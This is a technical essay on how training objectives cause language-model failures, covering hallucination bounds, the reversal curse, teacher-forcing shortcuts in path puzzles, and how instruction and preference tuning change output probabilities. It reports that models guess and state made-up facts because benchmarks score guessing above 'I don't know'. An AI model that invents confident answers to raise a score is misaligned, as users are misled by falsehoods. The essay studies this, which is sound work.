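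In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, none of them in autumn, when his birthday falls. Researchers call plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations.

Next-token training makes a model likely to state false facts. Suppose the training text gives many people's birthdays, and a model has to predict the date for someone it knows nothing about. It minimizes its loss by giving each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365, for a loss of 5.9 nats. If it gave "I don't know" a probability of 99% and divided the other 1% among the dates, its loss would be 10.5 nats, because the text contains a date. Training therefore favors spreading the probability over the dates. A program that draws an answer from these probabilities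 will produce a wrong date 364 times in 365.

Kalai and colleagues turn this into a general bound by comparing two jobs, writing true statements and recognizing them. They assume that the training text contains no errors, so any errors must come from the learning. Let *V* be the set of true statements and *E* the set of plausible false ones. Half of the items in the recognition test come from real text and are all true. The other half are random picks from *E*. To use a language model as the judge, we count a statement as accepted if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of false statements. Then

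$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

Here err is the probability that the model generates a false statement, and err_iiv (for "is it valid") is the share of test items that the judge gets wrong.

Each false statement that the judge accepts has a probability above 1/|*E*|, so the model generates accepted falsehoods at least as often as the test's random picks of false statements select them. Each true statement that the judge rejects has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|, so together they hold at most |*V*|/|*E*|. If they make up a larger share of real text, the model must put the missing probability elsewhere. Some of it may be on false statements, which adds to the model's error rate. The rest is on accepted statements, which then have more probability than their share of real text, and δ measures this mismatch. The factor of 2 appears because each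 kind of statement makes up half of the test.

Suppose the text mentions 1,000 people equally often. A model has learned 800 of their birthdays and spreads its probability evenly over all dates for the other 200. There are 1,000 true statements and 364,000 false ones. The judge accepts only the 800 birthdays the model has learned, so its mistakes are the 200 true statements it rejects. True statements make up half of the test and the judge gets a fifth of them wrong, so err_iiv is 0.1. The accepted statements have 80% of the probability both in the model and in the text, so δ is zero. The bound is 0.2 − 1,000/364,000, or 19.7%. The model's actual error rate is 0.2 × 364/365, or 19.9%.

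A model that never mentioned the other 200 people would make no errors, but it would predict text badly. It would put all of its probability on its accepted statements, which make up only 80% of the text, so δ would be 0.2 and the bound would no longer require any errors. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the rate at which the loss changes when we scale the probabilities of the accepted statements up or down, so a model with a large δ could reduce its loss just by rescaling them. Training should make that adjustment, and base models do tend to be well calibrated, meaning that answers they give a probability of 70% are right about 70% of the time. The base version of GPT-4 was well calibrated, at least on multiple-choice questions.

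### Facts that appear only once

The facts that appear only once in a model's training text help estimate how many facts are missing from it, which the model will have to guess. Suppose a collection of text mentions birthdays ten times: Einstein's five times, Darwin's three times, and those of two local officials once each. Two of the ten mentions, or 20%, are of a fact that appears only once. Alan Turing worked out that this share estimates the chance that the next mention will be of somebody new. If many facts made it into the collection only once, many others probably just missed it.

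Kalai and colleagues apply this to arbitrary facts, where each question has one correct answer chosen at random and no pattern helps. With a probability of at least 99%, any learning algorithm then satisfies

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta,$$

where sr is the share of the *N* training examples whose fact appears once, and |*E_c*| is the number of wrong answers to question *c*, which is 364 for birthdays. They summarize the result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, base models should get at least 20% of them wrong. The correction terms matter in small collections. With δ at zero, the bound is 7.7% for a million examples and 18% for 100 million. Kalai and colleagues also describe an algorithm whose error rate is no higher than about 20% in the larger case, so the bound is close to the best that a calibrated model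 can do.

GPT-4 recalls obscure people's birthdays poorly, as the bound would suggest. This cannot confirm the predicted rate, because outsiders do not know how often each birthday appears in the training text.

A model can also make errors about things that do follow a pattern, if it is badly suited to the pattern. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, which predicts each word from only the two before it. It can't distinguish "She lost it and was completely out of" from "He lost it and was completely out of", so it must choose wrongly between "her mind" and "his mind" at least half of the time. Similarly, when the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, probably because it reads the word as a few tokens. DeepSeek-R1, which writes a chain of thought, spelled the word out and counted one.

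### Objections to the bound

Kalai and colleagues point out that the bound applies to any model fitted to the distribution of text, whether or not it predicts one word at a time. The bound supports predicting a failure from a training objective, but a model trained on a different objective would have the same failure if it also matched the distribution.

Researchers also disagree about whether hallucination is inevitable. In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) claim that it is, for every model of any design. Their proof lists all possible models and questions, then defines the true answer to the first question as something other than the first model's answer, the true answer to the second question as something other than the second model's, and so on, so that every model is wrong somewhere. Kalai and colleagues reply to claims of this kind with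 the counterexample of a program that answers from a database and a calculator, otherwise outputs "I don't know", and so never hallucinates. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the proof counts every answer that differs from the defined truth as a hallucination, including "I don't know". The proof also defines the true answers to contradict the models, whereas facts such as birthdays are not defined that way.

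These mathematical results also depend on their assumptions. An earlier paper by Kalai and Vempala, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), had a version of the bound that left out questions and "I don't know" answers. *Innovation* (2026) notes that one form of that bound becomes uninformative once the training collection is large enough relative to the number of statements missing from it. Kalai and Vempala avoid this with an extra assumption about how the probabilities of facts are distributed. The error term in the 2025 bound shrinks as the collection grows, but that result assumes that correct answers are random and unrelated. Real facts are often related, as when a person's name suggests the decade and country of their birth.

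### Tests that reward guessing

The bound covers only base models, which developers train further, partly to reduce hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues attribute the hallucinations that persist to the tests developers use to measure progress. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing raises a model's expected score whenever it has any chance of being right. On 1,000 birthdays that it hasn't learned, its expected score would be about 2.7 points if it guessed and zero if it answered "I don't know". If two models have learned the same facts, one that always guesses ranks higher than one that sometimes answers "I don't know".

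The researchers examined ten popular benchmarks, including SWE-bench for programming and GPQA for science. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but graders following its instructions may still score "I don't know" lower than a fair answer that contains an invented fact.

They propose that tests state a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability *c* then expects a score of

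$$c - (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is greater than zero only if *c* is greater than *t*. The table shows the expected score for one answer. "I don't know" always scores zero.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Threshold 50%, penalty 1 | Threshold 75%, penalty 3 | Threshold 90%, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
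| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

(The paper lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

This applies teleological analysis to a different objective, the score that developers try to raise. The arithmetic is sound, but the empirical evidence is limited. Kalai and colleagues do not show how strongly benchmark scores influence training, and they did not train a model under the new scoring to see whether it hallucinates less. Mohsin and colleagues disagree with them about whether hallucination is inevitable, but agree that benchmarks that reward confidently made-up answers are one source of the problem.

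OpenAI's web post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), published when the paper came out, reported that GPT-5 hallucinated significantly less than earlier models but called the problem "stubbornly hard to fully solve". This is OpenAI's assessment of its own model, and three of the paper's four authors work there. Search tools also help reduce hallucinations, but Kalai and colleagues note that the usual scoring still rewards a guess when a search finds nothing.

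### Facts learned in one direction

Suppose a model trains on the sentence "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*". If *A* is the name and *B* the description, the loss on this sentence is

$$-\ln P(A) - \ln P(B \mid A).$$

When a name comes before its description in the training text, the model is trained to predict the description from the name, but not the name from the description. We should therefore expect it to do better when a question mentions the name first.

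An ideal predictor would not have this problem. People who write a fact in one order often write it in the other, sometimes in the same document, so an ideal predictor that had seen "*A* is *B*" would raise the probability of "*B* is *A*". *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) suggests that the weakness comes from how training changes the network. Learning the sentence may attach information about the description, *B*, to the network's representation of the name, *A*. Storing the reverse link at the same time would be useful, but each adjustment depends only on the current prediction, not on questions that might come later.

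To test for the failure, researchers invented celebrities whom no model could have read about. The training sentences put the name first for 30 of them and the description first for another 30, with 30 paraphrases of each fact. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 base models of several sizes on these sentences and then asked about the facts in both orders.

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
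|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

These scores are from the largest model, which has 175 billion parameters. A score near zero might hide partial learning, so the researchers also compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random one. Across twelve training runs they found no significant difference, and in eleven of them the correct name was slightly less probable than the random name. Larger models did no better. Increasing the number of examples from about 3,000 to 40,000 didn't help either, and neither did including other facts in both orders so that the model could pick up the pattern. However, models easily reversed the sentence when it was in the prompt, so they can make the inference.

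The researchers also asked GPT-4 about real people. It named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when asked to name the child in the pairs it got right, it succeeded 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This is weaker evidence because the reverse question starts from an obscure name, which could lower accuracy by itself, and nobody outside OpenAI knows in which order the training text gave each fact. Berglund and colleagues call their conclusion from it tentative. Base models from Meta's Llama 1 family showed the same pattern, so later training that discourages answers about private individuals can't be the whole explanation.

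### Changing the objective

If left-to-right training causes the reversal curse, a model trained in both directions should not have it. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text both forward and reversed, but kept chosen pieces such as names in their normal order. These models did far better on reversal tasks than standard models trained with the same amount of computation. The researchers also explain that more text does not solve the problem because most facts appear rarely, so even trillions of tokens leave many facts in only one order.

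*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which has a different training objective from Llama, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. Further training with a new method raised Llama's score by about 70 points, so the weakness does not seem to be built into the network.

Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) make the most thorough change to the objective in *Large Language Diffusion Models*. They trained LLaDA, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 2.3 trillion tokens to restore hidden tokens rather than predict the next one. For each training text, a program picks a probability between 0 and 1, hides each token with that probability, and trains the model to restore all the hidden tokens at once. To write a response, LLaDA starts with every token hidden and fills them in over several steps.

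To see why this should help, imagine a fact with two tokens, a name and a description. The chance that the name is hidden and the description visible is *t*(1 − *t*), which averages 1/6 over all values of *t*, and the chance of the reverse is the same. The model is therefore trained equally often to predict each token from the other, whereas a left-to-right model trained on text that puts the name first is never trained to predict the name from the description.

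Nie and colleagues tested this with 496 pairs of lines from famous Chinese poems. They gave models one line and asked for either the next line or the previous one.

| Model | Next line | Previous line | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 34.3% | 48.4 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.9% | 38.0% | 37.9 points |
| LLaDA 8B | 48.8% | 42.4% | 6.4 points |

The gap nearly disappears, as the derivation predicts, but mostly because LLaDA is much worse than the others at giving the next line. It is only a little better at giving the previous one, and its lead of 4.4 points over Qwen there is about 22 poems, which could be chance. The models also differ in training text. Nie and colleagues trained left-to-right models on the same text as LLaDA, but compared them on standard benchmarks and not on the poems. Together these studies are good evidence that the objective contributes to the failure. They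 cover models no later than early 2025, and the problem might not show in a current model if its training text included most well-known facts in both orders.

### A puzzle that needs planning

In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) separate text generation from training, two processes that people often confuse. When a model generates text, it reads its own earlier output, so its mistakes can accumulate. With a 1% chance of error per token, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is 87%. During training, the model instead reads the correct earlier tokens, whatever it would have written itself. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that this method, called teacher forcing, can prevent a model from learning some tasks.

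Their puzzle is a set of paths that all begin at one point. Suppose two paths start at 7, one through 3 and 9 to 4 and the other through 5 and 1 to 8. The model sees the links in random order:

1→8, 7→3, 9→4, 5→1, 3→9, 7→5.

It is also given the start, 7, and the goal, 8, and has to write the route 7, 5, 1, 8. This is easy to solve backward because only 1 leads to 8, only 5 leads to 1, and only 7 leads to 5.

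Under teacher forcing, the model has an easier way to get most of the route right. To predict what follows 7, 5, it can find the link that begins with 5 and copy the other end. This works for every step after the first choice, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call it the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading unintended cues from its trainer.

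The shortcut doesn't help with the first choice, between 3 and 5, which requires tracing the whole path back from the goal. Once the model has learned the shortcut, the only remaining training signal is whether this one token is right, and learning most of the backward procedure doesn't improve that prediction. Bachmann and Nagarajan show that, under certain assumptions, learning from this signal alone takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the path. For example, if each of five steps could be any of ten operations, there are 100,000 combinations to search.

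The researchers trained a small transformer, the pretrained GPT-2 large, and Mamba, a model with a different architecture, on 200,000 puzzles each. All three learned to solve the training puzzles perfectly. On new puzzles of exactly the same kind, their accuracy was about the same as picking a path at random, which is 20% with five paths. To check the explanation, the researchers forced the models to begin with a randomly chosen path. The models then followed it to the end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal. When the models made the first choice themselves, their accuracy on that choice was also at chance.

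Bachmann and Nagarajan then changed the training in two ways.

| Training | What the model sees when it predicts a point | Result on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The links and the correct earlier points | About chance |
| Reversed answer | The same, but the route runs from the goal to the start | Far better, even for models trained from scratch |
| Multi-token | The links, with meaningless filler instead of earlier points | Failure in most cases, success on some easier puzzles |

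Multi-token training removes the shortcut because the model can no longer read the correct earlier points. In most cases this made the task so hard that the models could not learn even the training puzzles. When training succeeded, the models also solved new puzzles, and they learned the later points of the route first, which suggests that they worked backward from the goal without being shown how. These results are limited evidence for multi-token training as a remedy, but fairly strong evidence that the shortcut caused the failure.

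Predicting this failure requires considering what a network learns first and what is left to learn afterward. Low probability doesn't explain it, because the models had plenty of examples and the test puzzles were no rarer than the training ones. Analyzing an ideal predictor wouldn't reveal it either, since a perfect next-token predictor would choose the right first step.

The experiment covers one family of puzzles and uses GPT-2, a model from 2019, so it does not measure planning in current models. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest avoiding the problem by training on answers that include the intermediate steps. A model that writes the route backward before giving its answer replaces the hard first choice with a series of easy ones, and reasoning training encourages models to write out such steps.

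### Predictions and explanations after the fact

Models were already known to state false facts, such as invented article titles, when Kalai and Vempala wrote their 2023 paper. The new prediction was that base models should hallucinate more on kinds of facts that often appear only once in the training data. Kalai and colleagues prove this link and cite follow-up work by Miao and Kearns for measurements. The scoring argument also explains something developers already knew. Its prediction that models will guess less if tests penalize wrong answers has not yet been tested in mainstream benchmarks.

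Two members of Berglund and colleagues' team unexpectedly noticed the reversal curse while working on another paper. The team only sketched an explanation of the cause and left a full one to future work. The sketch led to a testable prediction, that training in both directions would shrink the gap, and later experiments support it.

Of these failures, planning comes closest to having been predicted in advance. Other researchers had already reported that language models did badly on planning problems, but Bachmann and Nagarajan used the argument about teacher forcing to design their puzzle. From the same argument, they predicted which token the models would get wrong and identified two changes that might fix the error. Because they designed the puzzle to produce the failure, the result shows that the mechanism is real but not how often it matters.

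Bachmann and Nagarajan also conjecture that a model trained with teacher forcing will write stories with arbitrary conflicts and contrived endings. Many novels present a conflict, then a backstory, then a resolution that depends on the backstory, so the writer has to plan the backstory before writing the conflict. On their account, the model would learn to write plausible resolutions from the preceding text but not to plan for them. Bachmann and Nagarajan concede that this would be hard to test.

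## What instruction tuning and preference training change

All five models in the matched-pair tests had already gone through instruction tuning, so probability effects can survive that stage. The tests did not separate the influence of tuning from that of pretraining, so they don't show whether tuning weakened or strengthened the effects. We can use the preference training objective to work out what to expect, and researchers have since compared base models with their tuned versions directly.

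### Why a reward leaves the old probabilities in place

In preference training, people compare pairs of responses, and developers usually train a separate network to predict which response people will prefer. That network's score is the language model's reward. A model that only maximized this score could drift toward odd text that happens to score well, so developers often reduce the reward by a penalty that grows as the model's probabilities move away from their starting values.

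For a given prompt, let π₀(*y*) be the probability of response *y* before this training, π(*y*) its probability afterward and *r*(*y*) its reward. Training then maximizes

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \; - \; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

The second sum is the KL divergence between the new and old probabilities, and β sets how heavily it counts. To find the best π, define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

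where *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, D(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on π, and a divergence is never negative, so the objective is largest when π equals π*. This optimum is the pretrained model's probability times e^(*r*/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as Bayes' rule, with the pretrained model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Language model researchers largely rediscovered the formula, according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), which traces it to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics.

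If a right answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and β is 0.2, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of the right answer by e⁵, or about 148. When the pretrained probability of the right answer is 2%, its odds rise from 0.0204 to 3.03, which is a probability of 75%. When the pretrained probability is 50%, it rises to 99%. The table shows both cases for other values of β.

| β | Odds multiplied by | Answer that began at 2% | Answer that began at 50% | Gap |
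|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 5% | 73% | 68 points |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 13% | 88% | 75 points |
| 0.2 | 148 | 75% | 99% | 24 points |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.8% | Over 99.9% | 0.2 points |

The odds of the more likely answer are 49 times those of the other in every row, as they were before training. The accuracy gap was 48 points at the start. A mild reward widens it, and a strong one nearly closes it. A researcher who measured only accuracy would conclude from the last row that the probability effect had disappeared, although it remains in the odds.

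This example assumes that the reward favors the right answer. A rater would have to check the rot-13 message letter by letter to see that it decodes to "chanted" and not "changed". If both answers earn the same reward, the factor e^(*r*/β) cancels, and "changed" keeps its 2.2 to 1 advantage from the earlier example. If "changed" earns 0.1 more because it makes a more sensible sentence, its advantage grows to 2.2 × e^0.5, or about 3.6 to 1. This could well happen, because *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that annotators tend to favor responses that are more probable under the base model, even among equally correct ones. Preference training could therefore strengthen the effect of output probability.

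Preference training can also exaggerate weak preferences. If 60% of raters prefer one synonym to another, the usual reward model sets the difference in reward to the logarithm of the odds, ln 1.5, or 0.41. If the two words were equally probable before this training and the KL penalty weight β is 0.2, the optimal model uses the favored word 88% of the time. With β at 0.1, it does so 98% of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) uses a general result about two outcomes to show that optimal training would likewise make a model choose one synonym nearly always, even if raters have only a slight preference.

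The formula treats each prompt separately and assumes that training reaches the optimum. In a real network, all prompts share the same parameters, so training on one kind of request can change the answers to another.

### Which kinds of training include the penalty

Supervised instruction tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, but developers conventionally compute it only on the response tokens, according to *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues, 2025). A model minimizes this loss by matching the example responses, regardless of what the pretrained model would have written.

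| Training | What it optimizes | Penalty for leaving the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised instruction tuning | Next-token loss on example responses | None |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) | Score from a reward model | Usually an explicit penalty, sometimes combined with early stopping |
| Direct preference optimization (DPO) | Ranking the preferred response above the rejected one, without a separate reward model | Built into the loss through β |

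*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives two examples for the RLHF row. OpenAI's 2022 work on instruction-following models used a strong penalty, and an earlier summarization project used early stopping, which developers can combine with a penalty. Among the models compared below, Mistral 7B v0.3 had only supervised tuning, as far as its developer has said publicly, while the pipelines for Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 include DPO. Developers of the leading commercial models have published little about the size of any penalty. The starting model in these pipelines has usually already had supervised tuning, so pretrained probabilities enter the formula only as far as that tuning preserved them.

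Without a penalty for changing the pretrained probabilities, nothing in the objective preserves them, but the supervised stage is very short. Tülu-v2, one of the larger public collections, has 326,000 prompt-response pairs. Even at 1,000 tokens each, that would be about one token for every 46,000 in Llama 3.1's pretraining text. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (Alajrami, Tan and Aletras, 2025) cites Lin and colleagues (2024), who compared token probabilities before and after tuning. They found that most of the changes were in stylistic tokens, such as transitional words, and that the knowledge in the answers came from the untuned model.

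### Choosing at random

A model asked to answer A with a probability of 70% and B with 30% only has to assign those probabilities to its next token. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) gave GPT-4o this request 200 times at a temperature of 1, and it answered A every time. They measured error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the requested probabilities and the observed frequencies, and is 0.30 in this case.

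They then compared three base models with their tuned versions on five such requests, including a fair coin flip and a uniform choice from 1 to 5.

| Model | Average distance, base | Average distance, tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The base models were not good at this either, and each failed two of the five requests by the researchers' standard. One exception was Llama, which got better at the 70–30 choice after tuning. A second run with a different random seed gave the same ordering for all three models, so the averages are unlikely to be a sampling accident.

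To test whether any further training would have this effect, Jang and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-Coder, which starts from the same base model and adds trillions of tokens of pretraining without instructions. Its distance was 0.168, slightly lower than the base model's 0.203, while the instruction-tuned version's was 0.540. They also moved the parameters of base models gradually toward those of their tuned versions without changing the prompt, and the distance rose with each step. In OLMo 2, whose developers have released a model from every stage, the distance was 0.236 in the base model, 0.321 after supervised tuning, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Each stage starts from the previous one, so these figures do not show what each would do alone. But the rise after supervised tuning and the result for Mistral rule out preference training as the only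 cause.

Supervised tuning does not necessarily narrow a model's answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* measured how similar a model's outputs are to one another and found that fine-tuning could raise or lower this similarity toward the target, depending on the model and dataset. The objective implies this because it rewards a model for matching the variety in its examples. If each instruction comes with a single good response, there is little variety to match.

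Raising the temperature doesn't solve the problem. On some requests to GPT-4o, the log probability of the most likely answer was more than 14 nats higher than that of the next. Turning a 14-nat gap into a 70–30 split would require a temperature of 14/ln(0.7/0.3), or about 17, and OpenAI's interface allows at most 2.

When the researchers asked GPT-4o to describe the distribution instead, it was almost exactly right, with an average distance of 0.03 compared with 0.52 for plain sampling. However, the prompt had stated the distribution, so the model could copy it. Their test on 100 survey questions is better evidence, since the model had to know how Americans had answered. GPT-4o's answers were a distance of 0.22 from the real results when it was asked directly for the percentages, and 0.46 when it was asked to answer as 100 different people. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) also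 found that tuned models were as good as their base models, or better, at reporting real-world distributions. Tuning seems to damage a model's ability to draw from a distribution without removing what it has learned about it.

In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) compares base and tuned models by asking for a random whole number in a range and calculating the exact probability of each possible answer, rather than sampling answers. In all 15 pairs of models, the tuned version's distribution was further from uniform. For numbers from 1 to 30, the distance was 0.135 for the base version of Gemma 3 4B and 0.966 for the tuned version. When its reply had to begin with "Answer:", the tuned version gave 17 a probability of 1.000.

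Unlike the base models, the tuned models avoided round numbers. Base models gave interior multiples of 10 between 0.92 and 1.12 times as often as uniform random choice would, and tuned models between 0 and 0.12 times as often. A likely explanation is that round numbers do not look random, and the examples or raters used in tuning rewarded answers that do. The frequency of numbers in text is a less likely explanation, since round numbers are common there and GPT-4 counts most accurately when the answer is a round number. However, the base models saw two worked examples with the answers 4 and 9, while the tuned models saw a chat format, so the prompts could account for some of the difference.

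### Repeating what has just appeared

Next-token prediction also encourages a model to use the preceding text as evidence about what follows. A rare construction is stronger evidence about the writer than a common one, so after one occurrence, an ideal predictor should raise its probability estimate for a rare construction by a larger factor than for a common one.

In *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, Eberstadt (2026) measured how often language models reuse grammar from the previous turn of a conversation. The data were 707 short English dialogues in which models had replaced one speaker. A parser broke each utterance into rules, such as a noun phrase consisting of a determiner and a noun. Eberstadt counted how often each reply reused rules from the previous turn and, as a baseline, from a turn in an unrelated conversation. All sixteen Llama and Gemma models,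 eight base and eight tuned, reused more rules from the real previous turn, and the increase was larger for rarer rules in every model.

This frequency effect was smaller in the tuned model than in the base model in all eight pairs, though only barely for the smallest Gemma model. In Llama 3.1 70B, the coefficient that links the boost to a rule's frequency was −0.504 in the base model and −0.301 in the tuned one. If the logarithms are natural, a rule ten times rarer got a boost about 3.2 times as large in the base model and 2.0 times as large in the tuned one.

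Tuned models shared more grammatical rules with the previous turn overall because their replies contained more grammatical structure, which gave more chances for overlap. But when Eberstadt compared replies with equal amounts of structure, tuning lowered the odds of reusing a rule by about 40%. The real previous turn also shares a topic with the reply, so some of the reuse may come from subject matter rather than grammar.

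Tuning similarly changes how models respond to repeated single words. *Automatic or Controlled?* (Ren and Wang, 2026) had 15 models classify nouns such as "tiger" and "bus" as living or nonliving. Each noun appeared four times, with 1, 3, 7 or 15 other nouns in between. By the fourth time, the log-odds of the right label had risen by 5.0 to 6.9 in all seven base models, regardless of the number of nouns in between. Most of the eight tuned models gained less, and their gains usually shrank as that number increased. In the tuned 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, repetition lowered the odds of the right label.

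The base models' behavior is close to what an ideal predictor would do with a consistent list. If "tiger" was labeled "living" earlier, it should get that label again, however many lines have passed. When the researchers replaced the earlier labels with dots, the base models kept only about 15% of the gain from repetition, so most of the gain came from the earlier answers rather than the repeated word. Seven of the eight tuned models did worse with repetition when the labels were replaced. Ren and Wang accept that tuned models may have learned to avoid repetition in general.

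Repetition sped people up more on rare words than on common ones, but the models showed no effect of word frequency. Input probability also usually had little effect in the matched-pair tests.

### Inferring a prior from random strings

Cheng and colleagues inferred models' preferences among ciphers by asking which shift had produced a random string. Their method starts from the probabilities of all 26 shifts, from 0 to 25. For each string *i*, they take the logarithm of each shift's probability relative to a reference shift, which gives a list of numbers *yᵢ*, and they assume that

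$$y_i = u + \delta_i + \text{noise}.$$

Here *u* is the prior, in the same logarithmic form, and *δᵢ* is the evidence in the prompt. A random string favors no shift, so *δᵢ* is zero. The researchers then look for the *u* that best explains the data, with a mild preference for values near zero. Solving this by hand gives

$$\hat{u} = \frac{\sum_i y_i}{m + \tau\sigma^2},$$

where *m* is the number of strings, σ² is the variance of the noise and τ is the strength of the preference for zero. With many strings, this is simply the average of the *yᵢ*. If shift 3 leads shift 13 by an average of 1.5, the inferred prior makes it e^1.5, or 4.5 times, as probable. The calculation is therefore less elaborate than its description suggests, and its main advantage is an estimate of uncertainty. The researchers also checked that it recovered a known prior from artificial data.

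The Gemma 3 models' preference for low shifts may reflect a preference for certain numbers rather than certain ciphers, but Ansari's results make this less likely for Gemma 3 4B. When asked for a random number up to 30, its tuned version chose 17, which is not a low shift. The preference for low shifts fits better with how often Caesar's shift of 3 appears in text, although the two prompts were too different to settle the question.

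Cheng and colleagues also applied the method to questions about social groups that cannot be answered from the information given, so the right response is "unknown". Gemma 3 4B was about equally biased on disability and religion by a standard bias score. The inferred priors show that it rarely answered "unknown" on disability but usually did on religion, where its remaining answers leaned toward the stereotype.

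Running the method on the base versions of Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2, which are public, would test whether the priors over shifts come from pretraining.

### Weakened, kept and added

Tuning weakens the effects that depend on the immediate context. A repeated word helps tuned models less, especially after a delay, and seeing rare grammar raises its probability less. Tuned models also acquire habits that text frequency does not predict, such as avoiding round numbers and giving nearly all the probability to one answer when several are equally good.

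The effect of output probability probably remains after tuning, since it was large in tuned models such as GPT-4 and the reward formula gives a reason for it to persist. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) provides a small piece of direct evidence from sentences where Qwen3 models had to choose between "a" and "an". Base and tuned models did about equally well when the more common "a" was correct, but from 1.7 billion parameters upward, the base models did better when the rarer "an" was correct. Tuning therefore slightly increased the disadvantage of the less common answer on this task. Base models did not do better on every task, and the researchers attribute the differences to how closely each task resembles pretraining text.

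None of these studies compares rot-13 with rot-12 in a base model and its tuned version, so the evidence on task probability is the thinnest. The small open models that McCoy and colleagues tried scored zero on most tasks, so comparing accuracy would be uninformative. Ansari's method of calculating probabilities could avoid this problem, because a model gives the right decoding some probability even if it never produces it. The released stages of OLMo 2 would suit such a test.

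## Whether models trained to reason still show probability effects

Reasoning training rewards a model for correct answers, which is much closer to what someone using the model to decode a cipher wants than next-token prediction is. So we should expect it to shrink the probability effects. But these models still write their chains of thought one token at a time, so we first look at what a chain of thought does in a model without reasoning training.

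### Chain of thought without reasoning training

Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B single seven-letter words encoded in shift ciphers, using all 25 shifts for each word. They sorted the words into five groups by their probability under GPT-2, from words such as "mariner" and "shrines" in the most probable group to nonsense such as "xcbrouw" in the least probable.

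GPT-4 scored zero on most cipher shifts when it had to answer directly. Its average accuracy rose to 32% when the prompt included an example and instructions to decode one letter at a time. It was nearly perfect on an equivalent task that used numbers instead of letters, so it could do the arithmetic but did not apply it reliably to letters.

The researchers considered four things a model might be doing when it writes out its steps.

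| What the model does | Pattern we would see |
|---|---|
| Applies the rule exactly | 100% on every shift and word |
| Applies the rule with occasional slips | Accuracy falls as the number of steps per letter rises |
| Recalls tasks from its training text | High accuracy only on common shifts |
| Favors probable answers | Higher accuracy on common words than on nonsense |

We can work out the pattern for slips. To decode a letter, a model can count back *n* places or forward 26 − *n* places, whichever is shorter. If it gets each step wrong with probability ε, it decodes a seven-letter word correctly with probability

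$$(1-\varepsilon)^{7\min(n,\,26-n)}.$$

If ε were 1%, this would be 93% for shifts of 1 and 25, 81% for a shift of 3, 43% for 12 and 40% for 13. A shift of 13 should be the hardest.

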